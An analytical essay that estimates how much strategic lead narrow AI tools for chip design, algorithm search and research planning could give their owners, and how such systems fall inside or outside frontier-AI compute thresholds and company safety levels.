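Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020), in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that chips take years to design, so designers have to guess what future AI models will need. A company that finished six months sooner would guess better and have each generation's hardware half a year early. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, having the hardware early means about 22% more computing for the same money, or a lead of less than two months.

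The lead would grow if the company could shorten the gap between chip generations. Suppose it released a new generation every year instead of every two, and each still brought the same improvement. Its hardware factor would rise from 1.5 to 2.25 a year and its total growth from fourfold to sixfold, lengthening its lead by about three and a half months every year. That is the most valuable thing a design tool could plausibly do. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports one start-up's claim to have cut design times from months to days. But yearly generations would help much less if the improvement depends on a new manufacturing process that arrives every two or three years.

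Saving on design labour adds little leverage. If a company that spends $50 billion a year on AI hardware saved an entire $500 million design bill, it could buy 1% more chips, which is worth less than three days. Cheaper design may even shrink the leaders' advantage. Architect Labs wants software companies to have their own chips without hiring big design teams, and if it succeeds, more companies will be able to compete with Nvidia and Google.

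### Whether better chips would design better chips

The argument that chip-design systems could give much greater leverage depends on a feedback loop in which AI designs better hardware, which in turn advances AI. Mirhoseini and colleagues hoped for such a loop in 2021. Researchers at Forethought call it the chip technology feedback loop, and distinguish it from a faster loop in software and a slower one in which AI builds more chip factories.

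Whether the loop would run away depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next round. Suppose a tool first multiplies computing by m, and each round then adds a fraction r of the logarithm of the round before. If r is below 1, the total is

ln(m) × (1 + r + r² + …) = ln(m) / (1 − r)

With a first gain of 30% and r = 0.5, computing eventually increases by a factor of 1.69, and the lead is about 4.5 months, compared with 2.3 months without the loop. If r is 1, every round adds as much as the first, and the lead keeps growing. If r is above 1, the gains accelerate.

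For AlphaChip, r must be close to zero. It needs so little computing that Google could already give it a thousand times as much without a better TPU, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that its reward would limit it even then. The loop is more plausible for systems built on language models, which generally improve with more computing. One such system, AlphaEvolve, has proposed a simplification to a TPU circuit. These systems get much of their skill from general models, so they are also the chip-design systems that existing thresholds are most likely to cover.

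Fabrication limits how quickly any loop can complete a cycle. An advanced wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory. Packaging, testing and installation add more time, and a serious fault can force another round of design and fabrication. If a full cycle takes a year, even r = 1 with a first gain of 30% adds only 2.3 months of lead per year.

Factories are also scarce. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the great majority of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. A company with a better design must still compete with its rivals for TSMC's capacity. But scarcity also makes a better design more valuable. When nobody can get more wafers, a company that gets twice the computing from each one has an advantage that its rivals can't match just by spending more. A design tool would therefore be worth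 most to a company or state that already had a secure supply of wafers.

### Signs that a design tool has become a strategic asset

The most convincing evidence would be a finished chip that beat the best chips on sale by a wide margin in independent tests. Estimates made before manufacture are weaker evidence, as are comparisons with a simple core or an old academic program. To show that the AI tool caused the improvement, the company would need two teams to design the same block in the same manufacturing process, one with the AI and one with the best commercial software. Software licences have often prevented the publication of such comparisons, although Cadence's more recent rules allowed Cheng and colleagues to publish theirs.

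An inspector should look for an advantage that widens over several generations of chips, or for more frequent tape-outs without a matching rise in staff. A single good chip wouldn't be enough evidence of strategic leverage. If computing grows fourfold each year, a one-year lead requires four times as much computing as rivals have, and no published result for a design tool comes near that.

How a company treats its own design tool is also evidence of how much leverage the tool gives. Google released AlphaChip's code in 2022, after checking that it complied with export controls, and a trained model in 2024. It would probably not have done this if it believed the tool gave it a decisive lead, though it did keep private the TPU blocks on which it trains and tests its own versions. A firm that stopped publishing, withdrew its design software from sale and began reserving unusual amounts of factory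 capacity would deserve much closer attention. The US government already considers chip-design software sensitive enough to limit its export.

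## Estimating the leverage of systems that search for better algorithms

A system that searches for algorithms could help its owner sooner than a chip-design tool would, because a better algorithm can run on existing chips within days, while a better chip takes many months to reach a data centre. AlphaEvolve is the best-documented system of this kind, and each gain Google has measured from it in its AI computing is worth only a few days of lead. The leverage depends more on how many such gains a company could collect and whether they would build on one another.

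### How AlphaEvolve works

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks a program from its database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, along with their scores and any background the engineer has supplied.
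3. A Gemini model writes a change to the program.
4. The scorer runs the changed program and grades it.
5. The graded program goes into the database, where good ones can seed later rounds.

In the 2025 version, a small, fast Gemini model made many of the suggestions, and a larger one occasionally added better ones. The database also preserves variety, so the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

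One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries is short enough to explain in full. Google's data centres use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are half idle, so the spare capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve found a formula for ranking the available machines:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job needs half of each, the machine scores −3. If it needs half the processing capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the machine scores −5.8. Borg gives priority to machines with higher scores, so it tends to use up processors and memory evenly.

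AlphaEvolve could find this formula because Google had a simulator, built from records of past workloads, that could test each candidate. The testing had to be automatic because language models often make suggestions that don't work, and a search needs thousands of them, too many for people to judge. The scores also have to reward partial progress. When AlphaEvolve looked for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps, the scorer recorded the smallest number of multiplications each program reached and how often it reached that number.

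The need for a scorer limits the kinds of leverage such a system can provide. Results can be scored automatically in scheduling, compilers and much of mathematics. A navy with enough sonar recordings could probably score programs for detecting submarines, but nobody can automatically score a war plan. Even in mathematics, setting up the problem can be slow. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of mathematical discovery with AlphaEvolve, describes experts working for many months to find the goals and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

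### Predecessors and successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for faster matrix multiplication algorithms, and its AlphaDev (2023) searched for faster sorting algorithms. *MadEvolve* (2026), which applies the AlphaEvolve approach to cosmology, credits them with showing that search guided by a trained model can beat algorithms designed by people. FunSearch, also from 2023, used a language model to suggest changes to code. It could evolve only a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of suggestions, and did no better with larger models. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of suggestions, and it does better with better language models.

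AlphaEvolve, a specialised system built on general models, also surpassed the narrow system AlphaTensor at matrix multiplication, the only task AlphaTensor was built for.

Other developers copied the method quickly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source successors: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems. By September 2026, the method had become very cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a space, at a total cost of $28. The system was a single Python script with no database of past programs.

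Another successor, TTT-Discover, adjusts the language model's own parameters while it works on a problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with AlphaEvolve, which searches using only models that are already trained. The difference could matter legally because New York's compute threshold counts further training but not use, so the same search would add to a developer's total only if it adjusted the model's parameters.

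All Google Cloud customers have been able to use AlphaEvolve since July, according to Beyer (2026) in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. A rival can rent it or build a similar tool, so any lasting advantage has to come from something else, such as better scorers, unreleased language models or more computing power for the search.

### What the measured gains are worth

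The table applies the lead-time formula to the gains in the 2025 paper, assuming that no rival finds the same improvement.

| AlphaEvolve's result | Measured effect | Lead if frontier computing grows 4-fold a year | Lead if it grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | 1.8 days | 1.1 days |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel | 23% faster; 1% off Gemini's training time | 2.6 days | 1.6 days |
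| Attention kernel for running models | 32% faster in one configuration | No overall figure | No overall figure |
| TPU circuit | Unnecessary bits removed | No measured gain | No measured gain |

Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), repeats the scheduling and training figures. Google measured the scheduling gain across its data centres after introducing the formula, which had then been in use for more than a year. The measurements are good, but all of them are Google's own. Two days is probably too high an estimate for the scheduling gain, because the gain applies to all of Google's computing, much of which has nothing to do with training AI.

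A kernel is a small program that carries out one core calculation on a chip. Making it 23% faster cuts its running time by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%. If that saved only 1% of Gemini's training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total:

0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 0.053

Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%.

This saving came from AlphaEvolve improving the way the kernel divides large matrices into pieces that suit the chip. The faster kernel still does the same arithmetic as before, so AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery didn't contribute. That discovery was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49.

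The circuit change probably saved nothing in the finished chip because, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, design software used at a later stage independently found the same simplification. AlphaEvolve did save labour on tuning the kernel, which took days of automated experiments. Engineers would have needed weeks according to the announcement, or several months according to the paper.

Google has used AlphaEvolve more widely since then. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in its cache, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut extra writes to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. But the report gives no new total for computing saved, so nobody outside Google can update the table.

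Some customers made much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. If a frontier developer did the same for all its training, its lead would be about six months. But Google's engineers had already spent years on the code that trains Gemini, so Klarna's model probably had more waste left to remove.

### Whether the gains add up or run out

If computing grows fourfold a year and a 1% gain is worth 2.6 days, a company would need another 1% gain every 2.6 days to double its pace. That comes to about 139 a year:

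ln(4) / ln(1.01) ≈ 139

Each gain would need a suitable problem and a reliable scorer. The calculation also assumes that the gains multiply, which is often false for savings in separate parts of the same job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a simple formula for a job with two necessary parts:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the efficiency of the whole job, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of its parts. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, which makes A equal to 1. If AI makes the second part ten times as efficient, A rises to about 1.8. A hundredfold improvement raises it to 1.98, and no improvement to that part alone can raise it above 2. The company gets a burst of progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", and then the part that AI hasn't improved limits further progress.

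Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The first year of searching may therefore bring the largest gains, because the easiest savings are still available.

Training methods seem to have much more room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 on one basic measure fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. An AI system that found such improvements would give far more leverage than one that tuned kernels.

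The difficulty is scoring them. AlphaEvolve can afford to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. On an H100 chip running at the speed in the European Commission's example, that is

100 × 3,600 × (4.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about 1/57,000 of the European threshold for systemic risk. A search on this budget can test a new training method only on a tiny model, and the result may not hold for a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the frontier. If so, small tests would miss some of the most valuable ideas.

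### Many small gains and the AI R&D levels

The companies' levels for automated AI research require much larger effects than any of AlphaEvolve's published gains. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computation and algorithms together produce a ninefold gain. Against that baseline, AlphaEvolve's scheduling and training gains would have made progress less than 1% faster for one year, even if they had arrived together. The next table shows how many 1% gains a company would need in a year to reach each level, if the gains multiplied.

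| Level | Required pace | 1% gains needed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Google's acceleration level, if "substantially" meant 20% | 1.2 times normal | 44 |
| Anthropic's level for AI research | 2 times normal | 221 |
| OpenAI's Critical level | 5 times the 2024 pace | 883 |

The last row assumes that the gain in 2024 was also ninefold. OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps each researcher, so measuring efficiency gains can't show whether a model reaches it. A tool that saves kernel engineers weeks of work but doesn't help most of their colleagues would probably not qualify.

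Now suppose a company has 15 narrow tools, one for scheduling, another for compilers, another for chip layout, and so on. In one year each makes the company's computing 5% more effective, and the gains multiply. The total is

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1

which is a lead of more than six months if frontier computing grows fourfold a year. Yet each tool alone speeds up progress by only about 2%, so a test of any single one would find nothing alarming. All 15 together make the year's progress about a third faster than normal. That is still well below Anthropic's and OpenAI's levels, though Google might count it as substantial.

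An outcome threshold would capture the combined effect, and Google's safety policy lets the company judge its AI research levels partly by how much it has sped up its own research. But if 45 such tools doubled a company's pace for a year, the company would be a year ahead of a rival working at the normal pace by the time it could confirm the speedup from the annual figures.

The figures may still be unclear. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of how quickly AI algorithms as a whole improve, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The second rate is almost twice the first on a logarithmic scale, so outside estimates of the normal pace differ by nearly as much as the doubling that outsiders would have to detect. A company has better records of its own work, but it would still have to separate the effect of its tools from that of new chips and extra staff. Recovered data-centre capacity is especially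 hard to classify under Anthropic's rule, which doesn't count extra computing power towards the doubling.

### Whether automated research feeds on itself

Small gains would matter far more if each one made the next easier to find. AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the Gemini models it depends on. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and say each feedback cycle takes months.

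Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to measure the strength of such a loop across all AI research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient, which is one unit on a logarithmic scale, raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They estimate very roughly that each extra point has lately made AI research about 9% more productive, and that research effort turns into efficiency one for one. The share of a gain that comes back in the next round is then

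6.5 × 0.09 × 1 ≈ 0.6

As with the chip-design loop, the gains would accelerate only if this share passed 1, which would require each point to make research at least 15% more productive. At a share of 0.6, a lasting 1% gain in computing would eventually grow to about 2.5%, because 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini's training would then be worth about six and a half days.

By that estimate, a runaway loop is unlikely today, but the 9% has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule one out in the near future. AI's part in research is growing fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research staff now use 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind such figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

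Diminishing returns are a strong reason for doubt. In most industries, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes in its model of AI research. If the pace of progress rose with the square root of effort, for example, doubling the number of AI researchers would make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The same model distinguishes making AI labour cheaper from widening the range of tasks it can do. AlphaEvolve's savings mostly make AI labour cheaper. A company can run more AI researchers for the same money, but some tasks still need people.

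Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their baseline model it largely can, but when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, more labour was of little use without more computing power. It is unclear from the data which model is right.

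If computing power is the bottleneck, tools like AlphaEvolve become more valuable relative to AI agents that only add labour, because faster kernels and better scheduling leave more computing power for experiments. These tools may also help where the agents are weakest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs trained models. AlphaEvolve's 32% gain was in this kind of software. A company that combined such tools with agents might speed up its research more than tests of either one alone would suggest.

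## Judging whether research-planning systems are narrow at all

AlphaEvolve can start only after someone has chosen a problem and written a program to score the answers. Research-planning systems do much of the work that comes before that. They read the literature, propose hypotheses, rank them and plan experiments, and a few also run the experiments through laboratory robots. The best-known ones are general models with software around them, so a threshold on the underlying model may already apply. They therefore may not belong with AlphaChip among the narrow systems that escape the thresholds, even though each does one kind of job.

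### How Co-Scientist chooses an idea

Google introduced its AI co-scientist, running on Gemini 2.0, in February 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in May 2026. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor program splits it into steps for six agents, all based on Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes each agent's role. The first proposes hypotheses from the literature, and another groups similar ones to keep the search varied. A reviewer criticises each hypothesis for correctness and novelty. A ranking agent runs debates between pairs of hypotheses and picks a winner, and an evolution agent combines and refines the leading hypotheses. The sixth agent draws lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal.

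The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If one hypothesis has a rating d points above another, its expected chance of winning their debate is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent has about a 76% chance of winning a debate. At a typical setting, its rating rises by about 8 points if it wins and falls by about 24 if it loses. After many debates the ranking settles, and the system develops the highest-rated hypotheses.

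An Elo rating measures only which ideas Gemini prefers, so Google tested the method on a set of very hard science questions with known answers. The top-rated answer was right 78% of the time. This supports the ranking, although a question with a known answer is much easier to judge than a new hypothesis.

Laboratory tests are better evidence. Co-Scientist suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses a patient could plausibly take. It also proposed targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at those targets reduced scarring in small clumps of human liver tissue. Neither result shows that a treatment works in patients.

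The most famous test of Co-Scientist involved no new experiment. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and had not yet published the answer when they put the question to the system. After two days, it ranked their answer first. Penadés later told New Scientist that the parts of the answer had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. Much good science is done this way, but the test is weaker evidence about how the system would handle problems where some of the parts are missing.

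### Robin, Kosmos and a robotic laboratory

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built a system that also interprets the results of experiments. *Robin* (2025) describes how the system, Robin, searched for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's literature agents suggested helping the cells behind the retina to clear away waste, and listed drugs that might do it. People tested the drugs, an agent called Finch analysed the results, and Robin then proposed the next round of tests. The best drug it found was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

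FutureHouse went from the first idea to a finished paper in about two and a half months. Researchers had already suggested drugs of ripasudil's type for the wet form of the disease, so Robin's contribution was to propose them for the dry form and for a different reason. Finch also relied heavily on instructions written by experts. According to a Nature Asia press release, the treatments still need preclinical and clinical tests.

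Edison Scientific, a FutureHouse spinout, released Robin's successor, Kosmos, in November 2025. Kosmos works for up to 12 hours on a data set that scientists supply, and reads about 1,500 papers in a typical run. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate. Accuracy was above 80% for statements that came straight from data or literature, but only 58% for those that combined several findings into an interpretation, which is where a research director would most want help.

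OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes how the company connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory, removing people from the experimental loop almost entirely. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments on making proteins outside living cells, the robots carried them out, and the results went back to the model. After six rounds, the cost of making the test protein had fallen by 40%. This was a narrow problem with a score that machines could measure, so it resembles AlphaEvolve's work, with physical experiments in place of a simulator.

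### More ideas than anyone can test

Most laboratories have no such robots, and a planner that produces better ideas leaves them with the same amount of bench work to test each one. Suppose a team must test 20 hypotheses, on average, to find one that works. Each takes a week to plan and four weeks to test, so a success takes 100 weeks. A planner that did all the planning instantly would save 20 weeks. If it instead doubled the share of hypotheses that turned out to be right, without planning any faster, it would save 50.

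Faster planning alone moves the bottleneck to later stages such as testing and checking. Once planning takes no time, the team in the example still tests only one hypothesis every four weeks. Any extra ideas have to wait for the laboratory, so they give the planner's owner no further lead.

Rivals can also get access to the planners. Google is opening Co-Scientist to individual researchers. The drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer's crop science business and the US national laboratories have early access to a version for organisations. The laboratories are the most strategically interesting of these because they include the ones that design American nuclear weapons. A weapons laboratory has secret data and test facilities that a rival cannot rent. If a planner ever gives anyone a long lead, it will probably be an organisation like this, and the lead will come largely from the data and facilities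 it already had.

### A test for narrowness

To decide whether a system is narrow, an assessor can ask where its special ability came from. The three common answers have different consequences for the thresholds.

If the developer trained the model from scratch on one kind of data, as Google did with AlphaChip, the system is narrow. It isn't built on a general model, so the frontier AI laws and most company policies don't cover it.

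When a developer fine-tunes a general model, the result is specialised, and thresholds on the original usually still apply. One example is GPT-5.4-Cyber, which heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* places in a series of OpenAI models for particular fields. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer security requests, so part of its apparent skill was already in the general model. Although it works in only one field, it is not a narrow system, and OpenAI's levels for cyberattack apply to it.

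If a system's ability comes from software around a general model, the thresholds apply to the model, but testing the model alone can underestimate the system. Robin is one such system. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to the Japanese edition of the press release from Nature Asia. Co-Scientist is another, and Google DeepMind assessed it separately for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then built filters to flag unethical research goals.

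| System | Where the ability came from | Narrow? | Thresholds that may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Training from scratch on chip layouts | Yes | None |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fine-tuning of GPT-5.4 | No | Those on GPT-5.4, including OpenAI's cyber levels |
| GPT-4b micro | Further training of a small general model, mostly on proteins | Unclear | Depends on how much general ability is left |
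| Co-Scientist | Software around Gemini | No | Those on Gemini |
| Robin | Software around o4-mini and Claude 3.7 | No | Those on each model, but no developer's policy covers the whole |

GPT-4b micro is the hardest case in the table. OpenAI started with a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that the model improved predictably with size and data, as language models do. Retro Biosciences, a company working on ageing, used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. The model might now be able to do little except design proteins, in which case a rule based only on its origin would wrongly class it as general.

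An assessor can settle such cases by measuring how much general ability survives. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a measurement for a language model built on the Chinese model Qwen and trained to predict protein structures. The model's score on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. That is a noticeable loss, about 25 more wrong answers. But most questions in the test have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and Calpha is clearly still a general model. If its score had fallen to 15%, the fact that it was built on Qwen would have mattered only for counting computation.

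FutureHouse trained neither of the models that Robin uses, so American state law would not treat it as a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have tested their own model, but neither was required to test the two together inside Robin. The legal thresholds also exclude the computation that a planner uses while it works. That is a large omission for Co-Scientist, because most of its computation goes into checking hypotheses after Gemini has been trained.

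### The case that general models will absorb narrow ones

If general models come to do everything narrow systems do, the loophole for narrow systems might close without any change in the law. Pruet and colleagues think this is already happening, as "specialized functions yield to more general systems". They draw two lessons from the past decade. The first is that deep learning can solve any problem with a measurable goal, given enough data and computing power, which led to narrow systems such as AlphaGo. The second is that a great many of the problems people solve by thinking have measurable goals, which has made it possible to train one model on a huge range of problems at once.

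Until recently, protein design was a field for specialised models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that its general models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The figures come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

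OpenAI's second experiment was easier, because the models started with proteins that already worked and rewrote parts of them. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibody drugs, 179 still bound the target. In a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

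An example from codebreaking is more striking and closer to strategic leverage. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Experts had studied HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Its supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

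The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the mathematical grid on which HAWK rests, and it halves the effective length of the key. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸:

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times less work

The attack cannot yet break larger HAWK keys, but they would have to double in size to regain their intended strength, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack gave Anthropic no access to anyone's secrets. A state that found a similar flaw in a widely used signature scheme and kept it secret could forge software updates for its rivals' computers.

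Mythos Preview also made an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for protecting data, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack works only on a weakened version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling, and an attacker would need an impossible quantity of data. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary from outside the company, considers the AES and HAWK results very different in quality. The AES work is relevant here mainly because the model found the attack in a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

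An owner can therefore turn a discovery into power soonest in fields where results can be checked quickly. General models are also improving fastest in those fields, because the same checks can be used to score their answers during training.

Discoveries like this will probably get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI*, a projection of current trends by Google DeepMind researchers, conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls to about a quarter each year. At that rate, work that cost $100,000 in 2026 would cost about $1,600 in 2029. Cheaper codebreaking would help more countries find flaws and more defenders repair them, so any one state's lead might not last long.

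### The case that specialists will keep an edge

The protein study also contains the best evidence for the other side. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19%, nearly twice GPT-6.2's. The comparison is rough because success rates depend heavily on the targets and the laboratory method, but RFdiffusion was also already three years old. BindCraft, a specialised tool from 2025, had reported success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

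Specialising a general model doesn't always improve it much. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, has access to more than 50 scientific tools and databases. Heise online reports that its first version beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in a test of research skills. That modest lead for a purpose-built model suggests that general models may overtake fine-tuned specialists more easily than models trained from scratch on data that general models rarely see.

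In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that specialists have a lasting advantage. One reason they give is that a system with limited energy and computing power will usually do better at a task if it devotes all its resources to that task than if it spreads them over many. They also draw analogies with evolution, where a species that improves in one habitat often gets worse in others, and with markets, where buyers abandon a product that is too expensive or unreliable at the job they need done.

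They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. It says that no optimisation method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can outperform others only by suiting the problems it is used on. This argument is weaker than the one about resources. The theorem's average includes countless problems with no pattern, which nobody wants to solve. Useful problems have a lot in common, and a model that learns to write code for one can reuse the skill on thousands of others. GPT-6, for example, designed proteins partly by writing code.

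Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can quickly learn to exceed people at anything important, rather than a collection of narrow systems like AlphaChip. A regulator would have to treat such a system as general, because its owner could apply it to chip design one month and sonar the next.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler offered a different picture of specialisation, which he called "comprehensive AI services". He expected AI to grow as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones. Together, the services could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, although no part of the collection would need to be such an agent.

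The details of Drexler's scheme have held up poorly, since companies now sell one large language model for thousands of tasks that he expected separate systems to do. Co-Scientist looks rather like his scheme because its six agents each do a limited job, but all six run on the same general model. Drexler may have been right that people would divide the work into limited jobs but wrong to expect a separate system for each.

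The latest experiments fit that mixture best. In one set of 2026 trials, Claude models designed proteins to bind 16 targets, working for a day or two on each, and no human made decisions about the designs. The models read about the target, installed open-source specialised models, ran them, and picked the best candidates. Independent laboratories got interpretable results for 15 targets and found working designs for 14. Claude could succeed by using the specialised models well, without outperforming them. Co-Scientist can also use AlphaFold in some research collaborations.

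### What each outcome means for the gap

Existing thresholds would cover more if general models replaced narrow systems, but the coverage would be nominal unless developers tested for the right things. Mythos Preview is a general model from a large developer, so the frontier AI laws very probably apply to it. Yet Anthropic's safety policy has no level for cyberattack, and for now the company applies its automated research threshold only to AI research. Anthropic looked for cryptographic flaws although its policy did not require this, and it has helped university researchers build a test of codebreaking ability. Another company with the same policy wording could have done neither and still complied.

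The remedy in that case would be fairly easy. A developer already runs hundreds of tests on each new general model, and could add tests for chip design or undersea sensing without changing any legal definition. It would need experts to write them and, for military subjects, a government willing to share secrets. But the developer would be testing a model it already tests, often with the same staff, which is far easier than finding every small company with a clever narrow tool.

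If specialized models trained from scratch continue to outperform general models in their domains, better tests of general models won't detect the specialized ones. A submarine-tracking model would still fall outside every definition of a frontier model, however well regulators tested GPT-6 and Claude. Drexler's version of the future would be even harder to assess, because the leverage would come from the whole collection of services, and an assessor who examined them one at a time might find nothing worth reporting.

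General models already direct specialised ones. A developer can test such a combination by giving the general model the tools that its users will have, as Google tries to do under its safety policy. Testers would have learned little about those 14 successes, for example, if they had tested Claude without protein-design software. But a general model can also write the code for a new narrow model and train it. That training run might use a millionth of the computation in the legal thresholds, and the finished model would run without the general one. Even if the general model's developer tested and secured its own system perfectly, the narrow model could still pass to an owner with no duties at all.

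## Learning from biological design tools

Biology is the only field in which a government has set a separate compute threshold for reporting narrow models, far below the general one. The United States introduced it in October 2023 and revoked it fifteen months later, too soon to learn whether the reporting made the public safer. But researchers have since catalogued more than a thousand biological models, and their lists show fairly well which models such a threshold would catch or miss.

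### What the tools do

GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* defines these tools as systems that developers build from biological data, such as genetic sequences, to support research and engineering. Design tools propose something new, such as a protein or a stretch of DNA. Many of the largest work much like language models. They train on sequences written in the four letters of DNA or the twenty of proteins, predicting the next letter or letters that developers have hidden. A model that does this well has learned a good deal about which sequences work in living things.

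AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It doesn't itself design proteins, but designers use it to check whether a protein they have sketched would fold as intended. Evo 2 writes new DNA sequences up to about a million letters long. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory.

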